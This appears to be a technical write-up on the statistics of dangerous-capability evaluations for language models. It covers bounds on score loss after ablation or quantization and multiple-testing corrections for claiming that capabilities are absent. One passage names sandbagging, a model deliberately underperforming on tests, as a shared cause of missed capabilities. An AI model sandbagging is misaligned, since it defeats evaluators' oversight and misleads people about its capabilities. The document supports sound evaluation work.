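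This is good evidence that one model can lose several capabilities at once without much general damage. It is weaker evidence about a series of lasting changes, because switching off a module doesn't alter the remaining weights. The developer also has to choose the capabilities before training begins. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) relaxes that requirement by training removable adapters on a finished model, and scales the approach to 32 billion parameters. However, it targets unwanted behaviour rather than hazardous knowledge.

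### Why the result does not clear the original

In the two-score example, the model scores 45% after ten removals. Those removals were made to a copy, so the original still scores 60%. If the developer releases the original, or restores the removed parts for some customers, the lower score doesn't measure the safety of the model those customers receive.

Some removal methods are designed to produce two versions of a model, one with the dangerous capability and one without it. In one variant of Shilov and colleagues' model, the compute penalty on biology was 30% before the removal and 88% after it, so the same training run gave one model with considerable knowledge of biology and another with little. Roland and colleagues propose giving trusted users access to modules that are switched off for everyone else. Evaluators then need to judge each combination of modules that users can access separately.

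A high score on the modified model is better evidence about the original than a low score is. If the model can still do the hazardous task after losing ten components, the remaining weights are enough for the task, and the original contains those weights too. The original might still score lower if one of the removed components had been suppressing the skill, but that would be a reason to test the original further rather than clear it.

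## What can be proved about the total loss from the losses of the parts?

Losses measured one part at a time put no useful limit on the joint loss, because either of two components may be able to compensate for the other. To prove a limit, an evaluator has to measure something besides the score. The evaluator can measure how much the model's outputs change at each step of a series, which gives a simple bound that holds for any model. The evaluator can also measure how much each change shifts the signals inside the network. This shows where an error arises and how it grows, but it is much harder to turn into a statement about a capability.

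### Adding up the distances between successive models

Total variation measures how differently two models respond to the same prompt. If *P*(*y*) and *Q*(*y*) are the probabilities that they give output *y*, then

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|,

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The result is 0 for models that behave identically and 1 for models that never give the same output. An output here means the whole response. Suppose that a model answers A, B, C and D to a four-choice question with probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and that a change moves these to 68%, 12%, 10% and 10%. The total variation is 0.02.

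Total variation also equals the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for the same set of outputs. The outputs a grader would accept form one such set, so the chance of a correct answer can't differ by more than the total variation. The same limit holds for partial credit if every grade lies between 0 and 1. It also holds for a score averaged over many prompts if the evaluator averages the total variation over them too.

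For each output, the gap between the first and last models' probabilities is at most the sum of the gaps between successive models. This is the triangle inequality. If change *i* moves the model by at most εᵢ, then

|*M*(*f*₀) − *M*(*f*ₙ)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + ⋯ + εₙ.

The argument holds however the changes affect one another. In the running example, ten changes of at most 2 percentage points each can't lower the score from 80% to below 60%.

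Total variation is worth measuring even though ten step losses of two points give the same total, because a step loss describes only one score. A model that forgets 20 answers and learns 20 others has a step loss of zero, even though its behaviour has changed. The bound on total variation covers every score that can be computed from responses to the same prompts, and it limits gains as well as losses. Suppose a model scores 45% after ten changes, each with a total variation of at most 0.01. Sampling error aside, the original can't score above 55% on the same test, so it is also below the 60% threshold. A low score after modification is usually weak evidence about the original, but here it is informative because the total variation between the two models is small.

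The distances must be measured between successive models, because distances measured on fresh copies can miss redundant components, just as isolated losses can. The bound is also of little use when a removal works as intended, because the model's answers to hazardous questions must then change a lot. A 30-point fall in the score means a total variation of at least 0.30. The bound is more useful for checking ordinary tasks, or changes that should not affect the hazardous skill.

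In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) proved a similar result for causal models, which predict how a system responds to interventions. If a researcher simplifies such a model and then simplifies the result again, the error of the final model is at most the sum of the errors of the two steps. Ablation is an intervention, so the idea carries over to it. But the theorem is about finite causal models, and applying it to a language model would first require a causal model of that network.

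### Why KL divergence needs converting

Researchers often measure the effect of an ablation or of compression with KL divergence instead. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LoopQ*, for example, use it to tune a quantized model so that its predictions match the original's. The formula is

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) ln [*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)],

and the result is in nats. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so an evaluator can't simply add it up over a series.

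If the chance of "yes" on a yes-or-no question rises from 50% to 60% in ten steps of one percentage point, each step has a KL divergence of about 0.0002 nats, and the ten add up to 0.0020. The divergence between the first model and the last is 0.0204 nats, about ten times that sum. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so a change ten times as large as one step has about a hundred times the divergence.

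Pinsker's inequality solves the problem by converting each divergence into a limit on total variation:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

A step of 0.0002 nats moves the model by at most √0.0001 = 0.01, and ten such steps move it by at most 0.10. In the yes-or-no example, the true distance is also 0.10.

To keep each step within ε, the evaluator can require a divergence of at most 2ε². In the running example, a tolerance of 0.02 allows a divergence of 0.0008 nats, and halving the tolerance divides the allowed divergence by four. The conversion also works on a divergence averaged over prompts, because the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. Above 2 nats, the inequality gives a limit greater than 1, which any step would meet.

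### What happens over long outputs?

A language model writes its response one token at a time, and it is much easier to compare two models on the next token than on a whole response. If their next-token probabilities differ by at most δ in total variation after every possible beginning, the whole outputs of *T* tokens differ by at most

1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ.

If the two models have agreed on every earlier token, they can agree on the next one with probability at least 1 − δ. Once they differ on a token, the bound has to allow for the rest of the response differing too.

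KL divergence gives a tighter limit, because the divergence of the whole output is exactly the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over text that the first model writes. The evaluator can add these up and apply Pinsker's inequality once at the end, so the limit on total variation grows with the square root of the length. The table compares the methods for a total variation of 0.001 per token and a divergence of 0.000002 nats per token, which Pinsker's inequality would convert to the same 0.001.

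| Length of output | Limit from total variation per token | Limit from KL divergence per token | Limit from KL after ten such changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 100 tokens | 0.095 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.99995 | 0.10 | 1 |

It is therefore better to add KL divergences along a response, convert the sum to a bound on total variation, and then add those bounds across the series of changes. Even so, unless the changes are tiny, the total soon reaches 1 and rules nothing out. At 0.0002 nats per token, which looked very small in the single-answer example, ten changes reach that point after only 100 tokens. The bound can work well for a four-choice test, which needs only one token per answer, but it is unlikely to help with a task in which the model writes thousands of tokens while trying to break into a computer network.

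### How an error travels through the layers

Fang and colleagues study looped language models, which pass their input through the same group of layers several times. In a quantized model of this kind, the rounding errors from each pass carry into the next.

Let *e*ₜ be the distance between the internal states of the original and quantized models before pass *t*. After the pass, the difference between the states has two sources. The quantized layers compute something slightly different from what the original layers would compute on the same input, which adds a new local error of size εₜ. The inputs also already differed, and even the original layers would turn different inputs into different outputs. If the original layers stretch that earlier difference by a factor of at most γₜ, the triangle inequality gives

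*e*ₜ₊₁ ≤ εₜ + γₜ*e*ₜ.

The two models start from the same input, so *e*₀ = 0. Applying the rule over *T* passes gives

*e*_T ≤ Σ ετ × γτ₊₁ × γτ₊₂ × ⋯ × γ_T₋₁,

where the sum runs over the passes τ from 0 to *T* − 1. Each local error is multiplied by the stretch factors of all later passes. The derivation doesn't depend on the layers being the same each time, or on the change being quantization, so it also applies to an ordinary network with some ablated layers.

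The Lipschitz constant γ is the largest factor by which a stage can increase the distance between two inputs. The table shows its effect when every stage adds a local error of 0.01.

| γ at every stage | Limit after ten stages | Factor on the first error | Limit after fifty stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 5.2 | 455 |

If each stage multiplies earlier errors by a factor below 1, those errors fade and the total levels off. If the factor is exactly 1, the errors add. If it is above 1, the bound on the total grows exponentially with the number of stages, and the earliest errors count most because they pass through the most stages. The bound on whole outputs has no such factor because it compares finished responses, which no later layer can alter.

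### Which activations does the local error refer to?

Fang and colleagues measure each local error on the altered activations, which are the signals that reach the stage in the quantized model. An evaluator who tests fresh copies of the model measures it on the original activations instead. Both methods can give a valid bound, but they require different values of γ.

Suppose the original stage passes a signal on unchanged, while the altered stage multiplies it by 1.1. Earlier changes have raised the incoming signal from 1 to 2. The output is 2.2 instead of 1, so the true error is 1.2.

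| Local error measured on | γ taken from | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input | Original stage | 0.2 + 1.0 × 1 | 1.2 |
| Original input | Altered stage | 0.1 + 1.1 × 1 | 1.2 |
| Original input | Original stage | 0.1 + 1.0 × 1 | 1.1 |

The last combination is too low because it ignores how the altered stage affects the error already there. Evaluators can easily make this mistake because the combination uses only quantities they can measure by changing one stage of the original model at a time.

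The recursion can use local errors from fresh copies even when components are redundant. Switching off a redundant component changes the network's internal signals even if the answers stay the same, so the local error isn't zero.

Xu (2026), in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization*, proves a version that measures local errors on the original activations. It covers residual networks, the design behind most language models, in which each block adds its result to its input. If *K*ₘ is the Lipschitz constant of the quantized block *m* before this addition, the limit after *L* blocks is

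Σ ε_ℓ × (1 + *K*_ℓ₊₁) × (1 + *K*_ℓ₊₂) × ⋯ × (1 + *K*_L).

The extra 1 accounts for the input, which also passes through unchanged. No factor can be below 1, so the bound can never reflect an error shrinking, even if a block's output cancels part of it. With 32 blocks, a local error of 0.01 per block and *K* = 0.1 throughout, the bound is about 2.0, compared with 0.32 for a plain sum. With *K* = 1, it is more than 40 million.

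Houache, Traonmilin and Aujol (2026) note in *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. An evaluator therefore has to restrict the inputs to get a finite γ. Fang and colleagues need γ only on the straight line between the original and altered states, but finding those states requires running both models.

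### Do real networks amplify their errors?

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, measured how errors spread through five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, after storing their weights at 3-bit precision. They squared the error at each layer and divided it by the squared size of the original signal. If *R* is this relative error, *Q* is the part that a layer adds when it receives the original activations, and *G* is the factor by which the layer changes the error it receives, their approximation is

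*R*_ℓ₊₁ ≈ *G*_ℓ*R*_ℓ + *Q*_ℓ.

In the two smallest models, the middle layers kept amplifying the error. In the larger models, they mostly left it unchanged or reduced it slightly, apart from a few isolated peaks. The larger models also tended to introduce less error. Errors inherited from earlier layers made up most of the total at every depth, so the error found at a late layer is a poor basis for judging that layer.

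On a logarithmic scale, iterating the approximation accounted for 98% of the variation in the observed errors on HellaSwag and 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the approximation isn't a bound, because the exact equation has another term, for interactions and for overlap between old and new errors, which can be positive or negative. Zhou and colleagues found that this term mattered at some layers, particularly in the 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They also calculated each *G* from the activations of the finished quantized model, and anyone who can do that can measure the total error directly. The close fit therefore explains how the error arose but doesn't show that the total can be predicted in advance.

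The squared errors help explain why the triangle inequality often overestimates the total error. The total reaches the inequality's bound only when all the errors point in the same direction. If ten errors of 0.01 are perpendicular to one another and no layer stretches them, their squares add, and the total is 0.01 × √10, or about 0.032. The triangle inequality gives a bound of 0.10, about three times as much.

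### A bound that holds with high probability

Houache and colleagues describe worst-case bounds as pessimistic, because real inputs rarely produce the greatest possible stretch at every layer. Their alternative uses the stretch that actually occurs on inputs drawn from some distribution. For each layer, they take the mean and variance of two amounts: how much the layer stretches the incoming error, and how large an error its own rounding adds. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount, then gives a limit on the error after that layer. If *m* is the mean of the combined error and *v* its variance, the limit is

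*A* = *m* + √(*v*(1 − δ)/δ),

and it fails with probability at most δ. This limit feeds into the calculation for the next layer.

The chance that at least one of these limits fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances, even if the failures tend to happen together. The theorem therefore doesn't require the layers' errors to be independent, but this generality makes the limits looser. If a network has ten layers and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of failure overall, each layer gets 0.5%, and its limit lies about 14 standard deviations above the mean, even assuming that the theorem's separate limits on the size of the signals never fail. A simpler version applies the inequality once, to the error of the whole network, and needs only 4.4 standard deviations. The two limits aren't directly comparable, because the standard deviations refer to different quantities. The simpler version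 doesn't identify which layers are responsible for the error.

The probability is over inputs, so a guarantee based on ordinary text wouldn't cover questions about pathogens. The theorem also uses the true means and variances, so its guarantee may not hold when these are estimated from a sample. Houache and colleagues used the theory to choose which layers to store more precisely in networks that remove noise from images or generate them. The image quality was good, but they don't report how close their bound came to the observed error. Xu's simulations don't test the bound for residual networks either. Zhou and colleagues found close agreement in their experiments, but for an approximation, so their results don't show how close either bound is to the actual error.

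### Proving a limit on accuracy itself

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower limits on accuracy without the intermediate step. They studied 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list. Running such a model on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but much larger models have too many possible inputs for this to be practical. A compact proof takes less computation because it uses an explanation of how the model computes its answer.

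*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* compared 102 ways of constructing a proof and found that explanations more faithful to the model gave tighter limits. The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors". An explanation leaves small, patternless parts of the weights unaccounted for, and a proof that avoids checking every input must allow for the largest error each part could cause. These allowances build up through the network much as the local errors above do. This happens even in a model that only compares numbers, so a useful proof about a large language model's knowledge of chemistry is a long way off.

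### From an activation error to a capability score

Turning a bound on activations into a bound on a score takes several more steps. The final layer converts the activations into logits, one for each possible token, and the model turns these into probabilities. If no logit changes by more than η, the total variation distance between the original and changed next-token distributions is at most tanh(η/2), and so at most η/2.

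If the final layer can turn an activation error into a logit error up to ten times as large, the ten-stage example gives the following limits for a test with single-token answers.

| γ at every stage | Largest activation error | Largest change in any logit | Largest loss of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 22 points |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 46 points |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 2.6 | 86 points |

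None of these limits can guarantee that a model starting at 80% stays above 60%, although the local errors looked small.

The evaluator can often prove a tighter bound by looking at individual questions. If the model always picks the answer with the highest logit, a correct answer that leads by more than 2η will remain the highest. Suppose the original model answers 320 of 400 questions correctly, and only 28 of those answers lead by 2η or less. The score can then fall by at most 7 percentage points. For longer answers, the same check has to succeed at every token, because one changed token can alter everything that follows.

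Without such a proof, how well the size of an activation error predicts the score depends on which models are compared and how the error is measured. Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of quantized models to see whether the one with the smaller relative error also kept more of its performance. It did in 98.3% of pairs when the models differed only in numerical precision. When they differed in size, it did in 88% to 89% of pairs if the comparison used typical channels (individual components of the signal), but in 47.7%, no better than chance, if it used the total squared error over all channels and layers. The bounds above also apply to error over the whole signal, so a model with a smaller bound than another may not keep more of its performance.

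How much performance a model loses also depends on the task. At 3-bit precision, the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters kept 70% of its above-chance performance on common-sense questions but only about 24% on reasoning tasks. The errors in the weights were the same, but different tasks produce different activations, which can change how much those errors affect the output.

Reducing the activation error can make the model's predictions worse. In Xu's simulations of 4-bit quantization, a method that gives more weight to tokens where errors do more harm had about four times the output error of a standard method, but its estimated increase in the model's prediction loss was less than a third as large. The simulations used small artificial layers, and the loss was an approximation from the theory that motivated the method.

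In *EfficientXpert*, Zhao, Pitts and Qin (2025) removed 40% of the weights from two Llama models adapted to medicine or law, then tried a correction that adjusts an adapter to reduce the disturbance to each layer. The correction raised the share of performance kept by 10.5 and 3.1 percentage points in medicine, but lowered it by 1.1 and 2.6 points in law. When they removed half of the weights, the correction lowered performance in all four cases, by as much as 12.2 points. An evaluator who wants to limit the loss of a hazardous skill therefore has to test that skill, even if the layers stay close to their original outputs.

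## How likely is a wrong verdict when the tests are dependent?

Suppose a model has ten dangerous capabilities, and an evaluator runs one test for each. Each test has a 5% chance of missing its capability. The chance that at least one verdict is wrong can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and it tends to be lower when the errors coincide more often. When several tests check the same capability, coinciding errors instead make a wrong verdict more likely, because tests that fail together can't correct one another. This assumes the evaluator fixes the list of tests in advance, since choosing tests based on earlier results creates further problems.

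### The union bound

Let *N* be the number of wrong verdicts among *m* tests, and let test *i* be wrong with probability αᵢ. The average value of *N* is α₁ + α₂ + ⋯ + α*ₘ*, because averages add whether or not the errors are related. Whenever at least one verdict is wrong, *N* is at least 1, so the chance of that happening can't exceed the average of *N*:

P(at least one error) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + ⋯ + α*ₘ*.

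This is the union bound, the simplest composition bound for verdict errors. The table applies it to a model that has all ten capabilities.

| How the ten errors are related | Chance of at least one error | Average number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever occur together | 50% | 0.5 |
| Independent | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1% | 0.5 |
| All occur together | 5% | 0.5 |

However the tests depend on each other, the chance of a wrong verdict is between 5% and 50%. It can't be below 5% because each test alone has that chance of error.

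If the model has only three of the ten capabilities, only those three tests can miss a capability, and the bound falls to 15%. The evaluator doesn't know how many capabilities are present, so the safe assumption is that all ten are.

### Correcting a list of separate claims

Developers often report a separate verdict for each capability. To keep the chance of any false "absent" to at most 5%, the evaluator can give each of the ten tests an error rate of 5%/10 = 0.5%. This is the Bonferroni correction, and by the union bound it works under any dependence between the tests. The error rates don't have to be equal as long as they add up to 5%, so the evaluator could set a lower rate for the capability that would be worst to miss.

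In the running example, with a 60% threshold and 400 questions, an evaluator making one claim at a 5% error rate can call the capability absent if the model scores about 56% or less. For ten separate claims, the correction lowers this cutoff to about 53.7%.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never lists fewer capabilities as absent. Each p-value here is the chance of a result at least as low as the observed one if the capability were just at the threshold. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with α/(*m* − *k* + 1), stopping at the first one above its limit. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, uses this procedure for groups of up to 15 tests. The table shows the four smallest of ten invented p-values.

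| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.0053 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 |
| 0.0060 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 |
| 0.0200 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 |

Bonferroni allows the evaluator to list one capability as absent, and Holm allows three.

To see why Holm's procedure is valid, suppose that *m*₀ capabilities are present, and consider the first of these that the evaluator wrongly declares absent. The capabilities declared absent earlier were all absent, so all *m*₀ present capabilities were still undecided, and the limit on the p-value was at most α/*m*₀. Each present capability has at most an α/*m*₀ chance of producing a p-value that small. By the union bound, the chance that any of them does is at most α.

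The Šidák correction sets each test's error rate at 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*m*), or 0.512% for ten tests with an overall rate of 5%. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that this correction controls the overall error rate for independent tests, but that arbitrary dependence requires the Bonferroni correction. The gain over Bonferroni's 0.5% is too small to justify assuming independence.

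### Tests that share questions

When several models answer the same questions, comparisons between them are dependent, and the Bonferroni correction can be stricter than necessary. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and compared every pair. At a 5% error rate per comparison, at least one of the six comparisons showed a false difference in 19.2% of 2,000 simulations. If the comparisons had been independent, the rate would have been 26.5%. With the correction, it was 4.2%.

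Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant without a correction, but only three were significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. Under another defensible statistical model, one of those three was no longer significant, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033. Developers rely on comparisons like these when they argue that a new model is weaker than one already approved.

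Resampling methods can estimate how much the shared questions matter. Suppose that an evaluator compares ten changed models with a reference model on the same 400 questions:

1. Draw 400 questions at random from the set, allowing repeats, and keep all the models' answers to each question together.
2. Recalculate the ten differences, subtract the differences originally observed so that only sampling noise remains, and divide each result by its standard error.
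3. Record the largest of the ten values.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and use the value that the largest one exceeds in 5% of the repeats as the cutoff for all ten comparisons.

If the ten differences vary independently, the cutoff is about 2.57 standard errors, almost the same as Bonferroni's 2.58. If they are perfectly correlated, the cutoff drops to about 1.64, the value for a single test. In practice, the cutoff for positively correlated differences usually falls between these values.

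Arawjo (2026) writes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that comparisons that share items are strongly dependent, and offers software that adjusts all the intervals together. But Arawjo warns against using the bootstrap, a common form of resampling, to compute intervals when a test has fewer than 100 items. Resampling doesn't help if a model fails every question, because every new sample then contains only failures.

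### Claiming that every capability is absent

The evaluator may want to make only one claim, that the model has none of the ten capabilities. If the evaluator makes this claim only when all ten tests find nothing, each test can keep its full 5% error rate.

If the model has at least one of the ten capabilities, the evaluator can wrongly claim it has none only if the test for that capability misses it, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other nine results can prevent the false claim but can't raise its probability above 5%, however the results depend on one another.

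Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved this for quality control, where a buyer accepts a product only if it passes every test. One example was upholstery fabric with nine standards, for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. Berger observed that realistically modelling how all nine measurements vary together would be very hard, but testing each property separately is fairly easy.

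Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. The claim is false if any capability is present (a union), and the evaluator makes the claim only if every test is negative (an intersection). Berger also proved that, under mild conditions, the risk can come arbitrarily close to 5% when one capability is exactly at the threshold and all the others are far below it. The evaluator therefore can't generally relax the individual tests.

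Suppose that a model has all ten capabilities and that the test errors are independent. An uncorrected list of absent capabilities then has a 40.1% chance of containing a mistake. The single claim that all ten are absent would require all ten tests to miss, which has a chance of about one in ten trillion.

The guarantee applies only to the all-or-nothing claim. If nine tests find nothing and the tenth finds a capability, the evaluator can't report the other nine capabilities as absent without a correction and still claim a 5% error rate. The all-or-nothing claim is enough when a model will be released only if it is below every threshold, but a published table of verdicts needs the correction if readers will rely on each row.

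### How many failed attempts are enough?

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) defines absence as a success rate below a chosen threshold *p*₀. The evaluator runs *n* independent trials, counts the successes, and checks whether that count would be sufficiently unlikely if the true rate were *p*₀ or higher.

The calculation is simplest when the model never succeeds. At a success rate of *p*₀, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ, so the evaluator needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed and still unvalidated framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the numbers in the middle column. The last column applies the Bonferroni correction for ten separate claims.

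| Success rate to rule out | Failures needed for one claim | Failures needed per capability for ten claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 51 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,296 |

Correcting for ten claims takes about 77% more trials per capability. Ruling out a success rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many trials, so the choice of threshold matters far more than the correction. After 50 trials with no successes, an evaluator can rule out only rates above about 5.8%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi conclude that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims imply.

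These counts suit tasks that a model can't complete by guessing. On a four-choice test, the evaluator has to compare the score with a cutoff instead.

The trials also have to be independent. An evaluator might let a model attempt each of 29 tasks ten times and record 290 failures. If the trials are independent, this result rules out success rates above about 1%. If all ten attempts at a task have the same outcome, there are only 29 independent trials, which rule out success rates above about 10%. In Mandujano Reyes's simulations, ignoring groups of related questions made the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.1. When the factor is 2.1, the test gives less information than one with a quarter as many questions, all independent.

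A rule that requires zero successes on every test can also reject safe models. Suppose the threshold is a 1% success rate and a model's true rate is 0.1% for each of ten capabilities. The model has a 74% chance of passing one test of 299 trials, but only a 5% chance of passing all ten if the results are independent. If the evaluator instead runs 473 trials per capability and allows one success in each test, the model's chance of passing all ten rises to about 42%, and the chance of clearing a model that reaches the threshold on any capability is still below 5%. The evaluator has to choose the rule before seeing the results.

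Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential test, which checks after each trial whether the results already fit one of two success rates much better than the other. When the capability is truly absent, it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same guarantees. For several capabilities, they derive corrections based on Bonferroni and on the Simes test, which compares the *k*th smallest of *m* p-values with *k*α/*m*. The Simes test is valid for independent tests and for only some kinds of positive dependence. On its own, it can show that at least one capability is absent, but not which one.

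### Fewer series with errors, but more errors in each

When tests tend to err together, a series is less likely to contain any error, but a series that does contain one tends to contain more. *Data Gluttony* (Dale, Rodu et al., 2025) examines this in medical research, where many studies reuse the same patient records. If each of two tests errs with probability α, and *x* is the chance that one errs given that the other has, the chance of at least one error is α(2 − *x*). Stronger dependence increases *x*, which lowers this chance but raises the chance of two errors, α*x*, by the same amount, so the average number of errors stays at 2α.

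Dale and colleagues also simulated seven ineffective treatments in two designs. In one, all seven shared a control group of 100 patients, and in the other, each had its own.

| Number of false findings | Shared control group | Separate control groups |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 23.2% | 31.0% |
| Two or more | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Three or more | 2.9% | 0.4% |

When an evaluator compares several changed models with one reference model, the reference model plays the same role as the control group. If it happens to score too low in its only test run, the drop in every changed model's score will look too small.

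Dale and colleagues prove that anyone who is averse to risk and cares only about the number of errors should prefer independent tests to positively dependent ones that produce the same number on average. This doesn't establish which is better for dangerous capabilities. If missing one capability could lead to a catastrophe, the chance of any error matters most, and positive dependence reduces it by clustering the errors. Clustering is worse if the capabilities are much more dangerous in combination, for example if an attack requires both biological knowledge and the ability to plan around safeguards.

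Using separate data for each test makes the errors independent but leaves less data per test. In one of Dale and colleagues' examples, two treatments with real effects were compared with the same 100 control patients. Comparing each treatment with a different 50 of those patients raised the chance of missing its effect from 18.2% to 30.3%. With 1,000 control patients, the chance of a miss was negligible either way.

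### Three tests of the same capability

Suppose an evaluator runs three tests of one capability and calls it absent only if all three find nothing. Each test misses the capability 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three miss it in 0.1³ = 0.1% of cases. If the same circumstances cause every miss, all three miss it in 10% of cases, the same as for one test.

The Fréchet bounds give the possible range when the dependence is unknown. For tests with miss rates *p*₁ to *p*ₘ,

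max(0, *p*₁ + ⋯ + *p*ₘ − (*m* − 1)) ≤ P(all miss) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₘ).

The upper limit holds because the tests can't all miss together more often than any one of them misses. The lower limit comes from applying the union bound to the tests' success rates. For three tests with 10% miss rates, the chance that all three miss is between 0% and 10%. Srivastava recommends using these bounds for safeguards unless someone has shown that the safeguards fail independently.

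Even a rare common cause can account for most of the risk of a wrong verdict. In the table below, a common cause sometimes makes all three tests miss the capability at once, and the tests are otherwise independent. Each test still misses the capability 10% of the time overall.

| Chance that the common cause occurs | Chance that all three tests miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
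| 10% | 10% |

With a 1% common cause, no number of additional tests of the same kind can bring the chance of a joint miss below 1%.

In Bova and colleagues' formula, adding the sensitivities of two tests multiplies their chances of a miss, as if the tests were independent. Two tests that each miss 5% of the time would both miss 0.25% of the time. Bova and colleagues suggest treating overlapping tests as one composite test, but the evaluator then has to estimate its sensitivity.

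Repeating a test on the same data may confirm very little. Dale and colleagues simulated two groups of patients with identical survival and compared them after one year and after five. When the one-year comparison showed a false difference, the five-year comparison of the same patients also showed one in 84.8% of cases. An evaluator who reuses the same questions after a small change to a model could get similarly misleading agreement.

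### What makes tests fail together?

Weak elicitation, such as poor prompts, too few attempts or a version of the model that refuses, is probably the most serious shared cause of error because it can affect every capability at once. The model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The British government's AI Security Institute wants anyone who argues that a model lacks a capability to show why the evaluation was sufficient, for example with evidence that evaluators guarded against both problems. It considers such arguments less convincing the closer the results are to the danger threshold.

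The test harness, the software that runs the tests and records the results, can also introduce the same error in every test. For example, the faulty ablation code described earlier would have given wrong results about the components for any capability. An automated judge can have a similar effect. In one of Arawjo's examples, a judge whose ratings showed "substantial agreement" with humans still produced a highly significant but false finding. In simulations with numerical scores, the risk of false findings often peaked when agreement was almost perfect. Arawjo's software reduces this problem by estimating the judge's bias from a smaller set of human ratings and correcting for it.

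Questions shared between tests cause common errors if they are unusually hard, badly worded or unrepresentative of the real skill. A damaged component in the model can also cause common errors, even when the tests use different questions. For example, one attention head in Llama-3.2-3B affected both hazardous biology and general knowledge. Without it, a series of multiple-choice tests could wrongly suggest that the model had lost several separate kinds of knowledge.

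Resampling doesn't detect most of these problems. If a faulty harness marks every answer wrong, every new sample will contain the same wrong marks. Running more trials doesn't eliminate them either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that elicitation is too weak to reveal a capability at all, and that the test otherwise misses it 5% of the time. The total chance of a miss is 10% + 0.9 × 5% = 14.5%, and even unlimited trials would reduce this only to 10%. An intersection–union test has the same limitation, because its 5% guarantee assumes that each test really has a 5% error rate.

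Evaluators can reduce common causes of error by having the tests share less. Srivastava suggests looking for separate code, data, vendors and causes of failure before treating safeguards as independent, and the same checks make sense for tests. If three question sets are run through one harness, a fault in it can affect all three results. Three teams with their own prompts and software are less likely to make the same mistake. Running the tests on a model known to have the capability can also expose a faulty harness, although it won't reveal whether another model is sandbagging.

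### Measured correlations between evaluations

Models that score well on one general ability test tend to score well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites average correlations between benchmarks of 0.56 and 0.73 from two earlier studies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

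Safety tests show a more mixed pattern. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers 134 models, found a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. But the factor behind these two benchmarks was almost unrelated to the one behind TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer (correlation 0.01). *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.22 between tests of AI agents' safety, based on 18 models. One of its correlations was −0.64 with seven models and +0.02 with 18, so estimates from few models can be unreliable.

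For dangerous capabilities, Jin and colleagues found correlations of 0.33 to 0.56 between their measures of hazardous knowledge, resistance to persuasion and harmfulness of answers. These figures are also very uncertain because they come from only twelve models.

We can't calculate the chance of a joint miss directly from these correlations, because they are between scores rather than verdict errors. Two perfect tests of the same skill would have highly correlated scores and no errors. Tests of unrelated skills might have uncorrelated scores across models but still produce wrong verdicts together if they share a faulty harness.

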